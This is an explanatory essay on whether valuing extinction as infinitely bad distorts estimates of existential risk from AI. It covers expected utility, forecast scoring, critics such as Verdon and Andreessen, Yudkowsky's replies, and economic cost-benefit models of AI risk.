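# Infinite Stakes, Fear and Judgment About Existential Risk

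## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Familiar candidates include nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and asteroids, and the most prominent debate at present is about artificial intelligence. Some critics attack the judgment of people who worry about these dangers rather than their technical arguments. They say that anyone who regards extinction as infinitely bad, or as bad enough to outweigh every other consideration, will misjudge how likely it is. Whether the critics are right depends partly on the mathematics of decisions but mostly on how people judge risks, on which psychologists and economists have gathered a good deal of evidence.

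The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm must be permanent. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as horrible but endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to, and surveys definitions that differ on whether the loss is of potential or of expected value. So two people who both put the risk at 5% may disagree about whether it includes a worldwide dictatorship that never ends or only extinction.

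### Expected utility and infinite stakes

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty combines how likely each outcome is with how good or bad it would be. Utility is a number for the goodness or badness. The expected utility of an act is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, given that act:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The rule is to choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it keeps the walker dry but encumbered, with a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, for a total of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying it, 8 for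 a dry walk without it and 2 for getting wet, leaving it at home totals 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for carrying it, so the walker should leave it behind. The chance of rain and the walker's ranking of the outcomes are the same in both versions, and the answer changes because the gaps between the utilities do.

This is a standard for how people ought to choose. As a description of how they do choose, it often fails.

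The infinite-stakes framing treats one outcome in the sum as infinitely bad, or as so bad that any chance of it decides the matter. An infinite loss multiplied by one in ten or by one in a billion is still infinite, so the probability no longer affects the choice. Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, uses this reasoning. A large enough finite loss can have nearly the same effect, and if utility is unbounded (outcomes can be better or worse without limit), there is always a loss that large. Philosophers regard this as a real difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry, *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

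Public arguments rarely use the framing in such a pure form. *williamkiely's shortform*, a series of forum posts, quotes an account of the 2023 dispute over pausing AI development. The account says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted governments to ban the most advanced work, thought any measures could be justified. The narrator, not Yudkowsky, adds that the loss "could be infinite". The same passage puts Yudkowsky's p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, close to 100%. At that probability, the argument doesn't need an infinite loss, because an enormous but finite one would also justify drastic action.

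Gains can take the same form. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of faster technological progress. He criticises people who worry about existential risk, and on the podcast Manifold in 2026 he spoke of "unlimited upside in the universe".

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 100 events a 10% chance each, about 10 should happen, though luck can move the count by a few either way. If 30 happen, the forecaster's probabilities were too low, and if only one happens, they were too high. A single event is weak evidence of calibration, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should see one in ten of these events happen.

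Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau made this kind of check on 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters put the chance below 20%, and only half the time when they put it at 80% or more. The forecasts were informative, since it rained more often when the forecasters thought rain was more likely. But the higher probabilities were much too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

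He also proposed a way to put accuracy into one number. Take the probability given to each possible outcome, subtract 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not, square the differences and add them up, then average over all the forecasts. Where the only outcomes are "yes" and "no", a single forecast scores

2 × (f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Perfect forecasting scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. (Many people now drop the factor of 2, so that the worst score is 1.) A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it stays dry.

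The score rewards telling wet days from dry ones as well as calibration. Brier printed ten daily rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those days. Someone who couldn't tell one day from another could do no better than say 30% every day, which is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.42. The real forecasts scored 0.19 because they gave high chances of rain on most of the wet days and low chances on most of the dry days.

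It also gives forecasters no reason to state a probability other than the one they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 10% chance. Saying 10% gives an expected score of 2 × (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.18. Saying 30%, to be cautious, gives 0.26, and saying 0% gives 0.20. In general, someone who believes p and states f expects to do best when f equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

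### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

A forecast can be scored only once its outcome is known, and measuring calibration requires many outcomes. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive to record it. Forecasts of extinction could therefore be scored only if it hadn't happened, and the best score would always go to a forecaster who had given it a probability of zero.

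Long deadlines make forecasts harder to test, even for existential catastrophes that would leave survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If 2100 arrives without such a catastrophe, people will have waited most of a lifetime for weak evidence, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times in five. That outcome would be only about 1.25 times as probable on the sceptics' view as on the concerned group's (0.9988 against 0.80), even though the sceptics' forecast would score far better (about 0.000003 against 0.08).

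The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a chance of 1 in 1,000, another gives it 1 in 100,000, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 1.996 and 1.99996, almost the same, though the second forecaster thought the event a hundred times less likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore prefer a logarithmic rule, in which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The two forecasters would then get −6.9 and −11.5, and anyone who had said "impossible" would get minus infinity, which no later score could offset. This helps with rare events that people survive, but not with extinction itself.

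Researchers can test estimates of extinction risk only indirectly. They can score the same people on nearer events, as forecasting tournaments do, and check whether a person's probabilities are consistent with one another. Karger and colleagues also want to score how well forecasters predict each other's answers, though they admit that agreement may only reflect a shared misconception. Calling an estimate of extinction risk too high therefore means that it exceeds what the evidence warrants, which nobody can prove by counting how often extinction happens.

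### Error in weight and error in belief

People debating existential risk tend to confuse giving an outcome too much weight in a decision with believing it more likely than the evidence warrants. The example of a house fire shows the difference.

Ana and Ben own identical houses, each worth $300,000. According to fire records, such a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in the next year. A device that removes this risk for a year is worth about $300 to either owner, but each pays $15,000 for one.

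| | Chance of fire | Size of the loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and house price | 1 in 1,000 | $300,000 | $300 |
| Ana | 1 in 1,000 | $15 million | $15,000 |
| Ben | 1 in 20 | $300,000 | $15,000 |

Ana has the odds of a fire right but acts as if her house were worth fifty times its price, which is an error in weight. Ben makes an error in belief, because he values his house correctly but thinks a fire is fifty times more likely than the records warrant. Nobody could tell the two errors apart from the payments alone. If Ana and Ben saw the fire records, Ben should conclude that he paid too much, while Ana would agree with every figure and pay again next year. Either error can also occur in the opposite direction and lead to too little protection.

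Ben's mistake is much easier to prove than Ana's. Decision theorists usually treat utility as a measure of preference, and if Ana insists that she would give up $15 million to keep that house, no record can prove her wrong. With extinction, the dispute over weight is largely a moral one about how much the loss of all future generations should count. Bostrom has concluded that even a minuscule cut in the probability of existential catastrophe can matter more than saving a million lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in 2016 that it was hard to find a flaw in Bostrom's reasoning. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is existential risk a useless category?* nevertheless quotes a scenario of Häggström's to illustrate how such thinking might contribute to active harm. That worry is about weight, so a person could share it and still accept every published estimate of the risk.

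The critics have to show that Ana's mistake leads to Ben's, meaning that giving extinction enormous weight leads people to think it more likely. The formula for expected utility doesn't link the two, because probability and utility enter it separately. A person can call extinction infinitely bad and still put its chance at 0.1%. Any such link would be psychological, and experiments can look for it. The present dispute over AI is about probability as well as weight. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project differed by a factor of more than 150 in the probability alone, though this doesn't show which group was wrong.

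The probabilities people state may also differ from what they believe. Karger and colleagues report that some scholars want scoring rules that penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, since an underestimate could do far more harm. Karger and colleagues think this would corrupt the forecasts. They would have forecasters give unbiased numbers and policy-makers account for the unequal stakes when deciding what to do. They also predict that people who think the danger is imminent will be the most likely to favour overestimates and to deny that this is strategic. They offered this prediction as something to test, without data, but it suggests how a published probability could be high even when nobody's private belief is.

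### Three positions, and where they part

Verdon and other critics hold that the infinite-stakes framing corrupts judgment, leading people who adopt it to overrate the danger and seek control. Many people who worry about existential risk reply that their concern doesn't depend on infinite stakes, because the probability is high enough to justify precautions against any serious harm. A third view is that people underrate catastrophes more often than they overrate them, so any correction should usually raise their estimates of the risk. The last two views are compatible, and many people hold both.

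They part on six points:

- What infinity does to a decision. If an infinite loss makes the probability irrelevant, someone who believes in one has no need to exaggerate the odds, which is awkward for the critics.
- Whether severity raises estimates. The critics' case is strongest if there is a severity effect, a tendency to judge an event more likely because it would be worse.
- What fear does. It might push estimates up. It might instead produce probability neglect, where people react to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is, and that is closer to Ana's mistake than to Ben's.
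- Whether people crave predictability. Verdon says of the worried that they "can't live with that uncertainty" and would rather collapse the future into an outcome they know and can control.
- How worried groups behave. Like-minded people may talk one another into more extreme views, and a group that expects catastrophe may be slow to notice when it has been wrong.
- How accurate estimates have been. People tend to give near-zero probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and to ignore them otherwise, as Karger and colleagues note, so critics and worriers can both find support in the psychology of small chances. The record of forecasts that have already come due is a better guide to which mistake is the more common.

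## The case that infinite stakes corrupt judgment

In 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Guillaume Verdon for his p(doom). According to Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon said he didn't have one and that people who offered such numbers were doing "a very sloppy calculation". He thought their imaginations misled them and doubted that anyone could do the calculation properly.

### Frightening samples and chaos

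Verdon said a proper estimate would cover every possible future, not only those the brain "naturally steers towards". Evolution favoured people who dwelt on danger, so their descendants imagine frightening futures more readily than dull ones, and he thinks neurotic people do it all day. They then mistake what they have imagined for a fair sample and fail to normalise. Normalising means comparing the bad futures with all the possible ones, including the vast number nobody has thought of.

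Suppose that catastrophe has a 5% chance, and that a worrier is twenty times as likely to think of a bad future as of an equally probable good one. Bad futures will then make up (0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1), or about 51%, of those the worrier imagines. Anyone who took that share for the probability would overestimate the risk by about ten times. They would be misjudging the odds, as Ben did in the house-fire example. But the argument assumes that people estimate probabilities by sampling their own imaginations, and Verdon gave no evidence of how large the bias is. A person who knew its size could also correct for it, as pollsters do when they give less weight to a group they have oversampled.

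His second argument was about chaos. In a chaotic system a small error grows roughly as

δ(t) = δ(0) × e^(λt)

where δ(0) is the error at the start, t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed. If the error doubles every year, an error of one part in a million is as large as the quantity itself after twenty years. Verdon had worked at Google on quantum computing, and he compared civilisation with an experiment there in which even the biggest supercomputer could not estimate the probabilities of certain outcomes. Anyone who could forecast the future that well, he added, "would be very rich trading on the stock market".

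Chaos rules out detailed forecasts but often leaves broad ones possible. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Montreal on a given day ten years from now, yet January there will almost certainly be colder than July. It isn't obvious which kind of forecast predicting extinction resembles. Fridman replied that history and human nature still give some grounds for a rough estimate, as they do with nuclear weapons.

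The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. Estimates of doom are too high if fear biases the sample, but if chaos makes the probability unknowable, nobody can say whether 20% is too high or 0.1% is too low. Verdon himself doesn't hold to the second argument for long. In the same answer he said that the laws of physics favour systems that grow, and shortly afterwards he said that a few people seizing control through AI had "a much higher likelihood" than science-fiction scenarios.

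He also asks people who predict doom to trace the chain of events that leads to it and give a probability for each step. He says they very often include a step that is unphysical or highly unlikely. The request is reasonable, because ten steps that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all happening, and people who tell a detailed story easily forget this. But p(doom) covers every route to catastrophe, so it can be higher than the probability of any one story. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance of at least one happening. Verdon's own standard, a sum over all possible futures, requires including every route.

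### Control, friends and self-fulfilling fears

In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for Manifold, Verdon talked less about estimates than about the people who make them, whom he calls "doomers". He said they want to "kill variance", or narrow the range of possible futures, so that they can feel in control. He compared them to someone who can't bear to leave a water bottle at the edge of a table. He thinks this attitude is ruinous for a civilisation, because a society that stops exploring new ideas and only exploits the ones it has will eventually meet something it isn't prepared for.

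Hsu suggested that worried people would reply that they welcome variance as long as the chance of a disaster for humans stays as low as possible. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive innovations also come from the extremes. This is false as a general rule, since seat belts prevent some of the worst outcomes of driving without affecting the good ones. The claim could be true of AI if the only way to prevent a catastrophe were to stop the research.

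A wish for control is also a preference, and someone could have it while estimating every probability correctly. It would distort estimates only if people came to believe in doom because certainty about a bad future is easier to bear than uncertainty. Verdon also seems to believe that this happens, which is a psychological claim that experiments can test.

Verdon's account of the group relates more directly to estimates of risk. He thinks people in Berkeley come to believe a gloomy prediction by repeating it to one another. He says that someone whose friends are all effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good and is a major source of concern about AI) risks being "excommunicated" for changing their mind. So they reject contrary evidence, he says, and then find reasons for having rejected it.

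Verdon's evidence is anecdotal. He says he gets messages "all the time" from former doomers who were depressed until his philosophy rescued them, but people who read him and stayed worried have less reason to write. The interview offers a little evidence on each side. John Greer, who was making the documentary it was recorded for, said that someone there had objected to giving Verdon a platform. That sounds like a group that punishes dissent, but Verdon was speaking at Lighthaven, a venue at the centre of the community he was criticising, during a conference that Hsu described as a mix of doomers, founders, investors and professors.

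Verdon also argues that dwelling on doom helps bring it about. He uses the word "hyperstition" for self-fulfilling beliefs. Researchers obsessed with dangerous viruses might create one and let it escape, and a company that trains a model for cyberattacks ends up with a model that is good at them. He adds that the heads of AI companies heard the doomers describe an all-powerful machine and decided it would make a very valuable product.

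If he is right that this belief makes catastrophe more likely, the case for a low p(doom) gets weaker. His argument gives people a reason to talk about something else, but not a reason to think the danger is small.

There is some support for the part about companies, since Greer recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had given Eliezer Yudkowsky some of the credit. The broader effect is harder to find. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, considered the related claim that talk of existential risk has driven investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to reach $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that such talk was the cause and thought the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.)

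### Other critics, other versions

Sigal Samuel, a Vox journalist who trained in philosophy, makes a milder version of the charge in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, alongside work by people who regard AI as a normal technology, and each side convinced her while she was reading it. She compares this to the drawing that looks like a rabbit or a duck but never both at once. She concludes that each side is offering a worldview, in which assumptions, evidence, methods of prediction and values interlock. A reader who accepts the whole worldview may not notice that one part is faulty, or that it depends on a value they don't share.

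That last point is close to the critics' claim, because it suggests how a view about what matters could influence a view about what will happen without anyone noticing. But Samuel says it of both camps, and her evidence is her own difficulty in weighing them. The people she interviewed also don't rely on small probabilities. Yudkowsky put the chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone at 99.5%, and Soares put it above 95% and objected even to the word "risk". Both figures assume that someone builds such an AI, so they may be higher than the same person's p(doom), which also depends on whether anyone does.

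In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They object to the attention these papers give to the "maximum possible negative consequences" of AI. They argue that words like "existential" and "apocalyptic" attract the media and politicians, leaving less attention for other problems. They also found that almost none of the papers discussed what an uncontrollable AI would need in order to exist, such as chips, data centres, investment and political support.

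Many of the papers calculate probabilities or dates, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesswork look precise and turns the people doing it into "experts". The numbers also create pressure to act, because saying that a measure would cut the risk by a given percentage implies that someone should take it. Some of the numbers they object to are low, and one paper in the review suggests that a certain kind of AI system could bring the risk of existential catastrophe down to about 0.05%. Their complaint is therefore about false confidence, which can make an estimate too low as easily as too high.

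The review has limits as evidence for the charge. The researchers searched for papers containing phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so they were likely to find dramatic language. They ran the search in September 2024, before the AI systems of the past two years existed. They also didn't study readers, so their claims about the psychological effect of numbers and of talk about sudden takeovers remain hypotheses.

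The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was much blunter. According to Shin (2023), he wrote "Why AI will save the world" because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. In the essay, Andreessen (2023) says that concern about AI risk has become a cult, and places it in a long Western tradition of sects that expect the apocalypse. He says members hold extreme views because they have worked one another up, and that they can't say what evidence would prove them wrong.

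Andreessen also divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the two groups that favoured banning alcohol in the United States, one from conviction and the other for profit. Only the Baptists' judgment could be corrupted, since a bootlegger who exaggerates the danger to make money may know the odds perfectly well. In a later post, which Clarke quotes in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Andreessen makes both accusations, calling the movement's inner circle "a Berkeley lifestyle grift" and its outer circle young people who "believe the propaganda and ruin their lives".

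Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu developed the complaint about evidence in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They treated Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a standard case for doom, expected evidence for the claim in its title and said they didn't find it. If nothing that happens could count against a prediction, the people who make it have no reason to correct it. The criticism addresses only one book, though, and someone could reject that book and still put p(doom) at 10% for other reasons.

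### Who actually speaks of infinity

Verdon doesn't accuse his opponents, in either interview, of treating extinction as infinitely bad. He comes closest when he tells Fridman that no amount of central control will ever guarantee safety, because someone who is 99.99% safe can always ask for 99.999%.

An infinite loss would justify this, because any further cut in the risk would be worth any sacrifice. With a finite loss, each extra nine is worth less than the last. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes a risk of 9 in 10,000, and the next nine removes a tenth as much, so it is worth only a tenth as much. Eventually another nine isn't worth the sacrifice it requires and the demands stop, although with a loss as large as extinction this could take a long time. Verdon gave no example of anyone who would keep demanding more safety forever, though he said that some advocates of AI safety had proposed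 worldwide surveillance.

The other critics don't show it either. Andreessen objects to people who demand drastic measures because nobody can rule out a catastrophe, which amounts to treating any chance of one as enough. The journalist Dylan Matthews, writing earlier about donations to prevent AI catastrophe, compared the case for them to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff seems to require a costly act. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* answers that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he was criticising, had rejected such reasoning years before. Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, had invented Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle. The plainest mention of an infinite loss still comes from the narrator, in the account of the 2023 dispute over a pause.

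### A chain of claims to test

The critics seldom spell out how enormous stakes would lead to a wrong probability. Put together, their arguments suggest five steps, and each could turn out to be false:

1. Huge stakes draw attention. If so, people who think extinction far worse than other disasters should spend more time thinking about it than equally well-informed people who don't.
2. Attention makes bad futures vivid. People who have dwelt on a catastrophe should be able to picture it in more detail than they can picture a good outcome.
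3. Vividness raises the estimate. Researchers could give two groups the same facts about a danger, one in dry language and the other as a gripping story, and compare the probabilities they state.
4. The group rewards high estimates. Members whose p(doom) is low should lose friends, jobs or standing, and estimates should rise after like-minded people talk.
5. Correction stops. Believers should refuse to name evidence that would lower their estimate, or should keep the estimate unchanged when such evidence arrives.

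The third step matters most. Without it, the first two steps produce someone who thinks about extinction constantly but is right about the odds. The fourth and fifth steps could inflate estimates even if the stakes played no part, as they might among investors who all own the same shares, but then the cause would be the group rather than how its members value extinction. No step requires the loss to be infinite, since an enormous finite loss would hold people's attention just as well.

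Surveys alone can't establish whether thinking about extinction, or joining others who worry about it, makes people judge it more likely, because the belief may come first. People may think hard about extinction because they already believe it likely, and a group that worries about AI will attract newcomers whose estimates were already high. Experiments that randomly assign people to different descriptions or discussions can separate these explanations, at least for less dramatic dangers.

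The size of the effect matters too. A bias that raised a risk estimate from 5% to 6% would hardly affect the debate. If the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project were right, bias and honest error together would have to explain the whole 150-fold gap between them and the concerned group.

### The same chain applied to Verdon

Verdon's own views have much the same structure. He told Manifold that nobody can "put a price on" what AI might do for human intelligence and lifespan, and that what would be lost by stopping it now can't be estimated. If any chance of such a gain outweighs every danger, he is applying the infinite-stakes framing to AI's benefits instead of its risks.

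Verdon also fears a catastrophe, in which a world government takes over the leading AI laboratories, persuades the public that AI is too dangerous for ordinary people and uses a single powerful system to control what they think. "I would rather die than let that outcome happen," he said, though he also offered to move to Mars. If that regime lasted forever, it would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Verdon also imagines the stagnant society going extinct because it fails to stop an asteroid.

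A critic could argue that most of the five steps apply to him. The stakes he describes are enormous and his picture of them is vivid. His estimate is high, since he could "pretty much guarantee" that concentrated power over AI would end up serving selfish people. He has a movement around him, and says he deliberately took a position opposite to the prevailing one because social media rewarded extremes. He has a better defence on the last step, because he says he wants to be challenged and encourages followers to break away and start rival versions of his philosophy, though they may not do so on this question. None of this shows that he is wrong about tyranny, and he can cite plenty of history to support his view. But if this chain of steps is a good reason to distrust a p(doom), it is also a reason to distrust his confidence about what regulation would lead to.

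Verdon also has money at stake. He founded Extropic, which is developing computer hardware for generative AI and raised $14.1 million in its first funding round in 2023. In 2026 he spoke of getting 10,000 times more intelligence from each watt. Strict limits on AI or computing power could hurt that business. When he predicted on Manifold that the next boom would come from hardware like his, he added, "Obviously, I'm biased here." Andreessen invests in technology companies for a living. Barnett and colleagues published their criticism on the website of Mechanize, which sells training environments for AI models to the leading laboratories.

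These interests are a reason to check the critics' claims, particularly those they ask readers to take on trust. They don't refute the claims, because an argument about biased sampling is no weaker when the person making it has something to sell. Likewise, if the people Verdon criticises give a step-by-step argument for a high p(doom), their anxieties and friendships don't make any of the steps false. But if someone offers the number as a hunch, listeners have only that person's judgment to rely on, and evidence that it is biased is a good reason to discount the number.

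## The case that the worry rests on ordinary probabilities

Many people who worry about AI deny that they are making a modern Pascal's wager. They say the danger is likely enough to act on, for the same reasons that people insure houses and inspect bridges. If so, the worry makes sense even if extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. But a p(doom) of 10%, though not a tiny probability, can still be a large overestimate.

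### High stakes and low odds

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, argued that Pascal's wager fails because the probability of the reward is tiny and equally tiny probabilities favor not believing, not because the reward is so large. A different god, for example, might punish people for believing in the Christian one. An argument with a large payoff and a decent probability has neither fault. His example was cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine will revive them. He complained that critics hear about the payoff, reason that the argument would work even if the chance were tiny, and conclude that the chance is tiny.

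Yudkowsky reverses the critics' charge, arguing that huge stakes lead sceptics to underrate a probability. He had no more data than the critics did and relied on conversations in which he had seen this happen.

By 2013 he had also disavowed any argument for work on existential risk that multiplies a tiny probability by a vast impact. He reasoned that if one danger has only a tiny chance of deciding humanity's future, some other danger probably has a much larger chance, and the effort should go there. He also thinks it is bad form to argue that a probability can be as small as you like, because someone who argues that way no longer has to care about the evidence. He regrets coining the term "Pascal's mugging" because people now apply it to any charity with high stakes, whatever the odds.

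The 2009 post does invoke infinity, though. Yudkowsky wrote that if humanity could have an infinite future and ended up with a merely very long one, that single mistake would outweigh all its finite mistakes. This states the infinite-stakes framing more plainly than anything the critics quote. He defended it by saying that an endless future is reasonably probable on its merits, because many simple laws of physics would allow one, even if the known laws don't. But if the loss really is infinite, it would outweigh everything else at any probability, so the argument doesn't depend on an endless future being reasonably probable. Still, he has consistently rejected reliance on low odds.

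### How small is too small?

Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, suggests one in a million as a cautious threshold above which people should weigh a risk in the usual way and not dismiss it as a Pascal's mugging. People already do this in many fields. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet every airliner can land on its remaining engine, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Lewis puts the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash at no more than one in a million flights. Perhaps one building in a million collapses each year, and people still take building inspection seriously.

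Airlines and builders, however, can learn from past failures. With millions of flights a year, a one-in-a-million risk leads to actual crashes, so the industry can see whether its precautions work. There is no such record for extinction, which makes Lewis's asteroid example a closer comparison. He puts the chance of a planet-killing impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, which is at or below his own threshold, yet astronomers still search for such objects and have tested ways of deflecting them.

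Whether a risk looks negligible also depends on how you divide it up. Lewis estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who did it every day for eighty years would have about a one in five chance of being hurt. Lewis would therefore take a risk seriously if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, a blog post, sets a higher threshold of about 1 in 10,000, and observes that people tend to dismiss an argument as a Pascal's wager only when its conclusion would require them to change their lives.

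AI safety workers give probabilities far above either threshold. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan describes asking them how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next ten years. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody gave a tiny probability and relied on the size of the future to make up for it. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair, and Brennan thinks that is plenty to justify strict regulation.

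These answers show what the workers believe, not whether their estimates are accurate. Brennan gives two reasons for caution. First, people who conclude that AI will merely automate software find other jobs, so those who remain are the ones AI frightens. Second, a person who says 50% can feel moderate among colleagues who say 99%. The second reason is close to Verdon's complaint about groups, though Brennan shares some of the worry.

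### What would it be worth paying?

Cost-benefit analysis puts a price on such risks. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive mostly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each demand $1,000 to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they demand $10 million for one expected death, and that is the value of a statistical life.

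The United States has about 340 million people. If a policy cuts the chance that they all die by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 340,000 lives on average, and the benefit is

0.001 × 340,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $3.4 trillion

or $10,000 per American. The sum puts no weight on future people, or on anyone in other countries.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the case with more cautious figures. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion, so each American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9. With 330 million Americans and each life valued at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the same 0.1-point reduction in risk is worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting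 at 7% a year reduces that to $646 billion. They expect a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion. Americans alive today would get about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, which is more than the programme's expected cost.

The argument then depends on the programme reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to picture an enormous set of worlds that fit the available evidence about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think this is a low bar but admit that they haven't fully defended the claim. On their figures, the programme would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points. That is about a thirtieth of the total risk, which they put at about 1.85% per decade, based on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. But if the sceptics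 in the Forecasting Research Institute's project are right, and AI has only a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, work on AI could contribute little of the 0.06 points in ten years.

The case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to forecast an unprecedented event. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad happen about once a century, cutting their yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures in their programme would cost.

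The $3.4 trillion calculation assumes that the value of removing a risk is proportional to the size of the risk. This is reasonable for small risks like those in the wage data. It is not reasonable for large ones, since it implies that an ordinary American would pay $1 million to remove a 10% risk of death, and few have $1 million. The calculation also treats 340,000 expected deaths as equally bad whether they happen separately or come from a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies together. Anyone who thinks the second is worse will find the $3.4 trillion estimate too low.

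### When extra wealth stops helping

Money matters less to people the more of it they have. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built this into a model of how much extinction risk people should accept for AI that makes them much richer. He measured the utility of a year of life as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where c is consumption, γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death, which counts as zero. If γ is greater than 1, utility is bounded, because no amount of consumption can raise it above ū. If γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, which has no upper limit.

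Suppose γ is 2, and call today's consumption 1. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, which makes ū equal to 7 and today's utility 7 − 1 = 6. Infinite wealth would raise utility only to 7. If people otherwise stayed as rich as they are now, they should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. But they would grow about 2% richer each year without AI, and with Jones's other assumptions this halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

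The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth accepting in the model.

| | AI brings 10% growth a year | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 1 or less, infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. Treating the gains as infinite therefore makes people reckless. When γ is above 1, utility is bounded, so the probability matters again. At γ = 2, AI that brings 10% growth is worth having at a 2% risk of extinction but not at a 10% risk, unless it also lengthens lives. Longer lives matter so much because the bound limits how good a year can be, but not how many years people live.

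Jones points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same kind of utility function. They caution that it uses one number for both people's willingness to shift consumption over time and humanity's willingness to risk extinction, and that nobody knows whether the same number fits both.

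Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, examined the cost of precautions, again with bounded utility and no weight on future people. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the simulations, the best level was zero because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones said in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school that even a 1% probability would justify economically large action.

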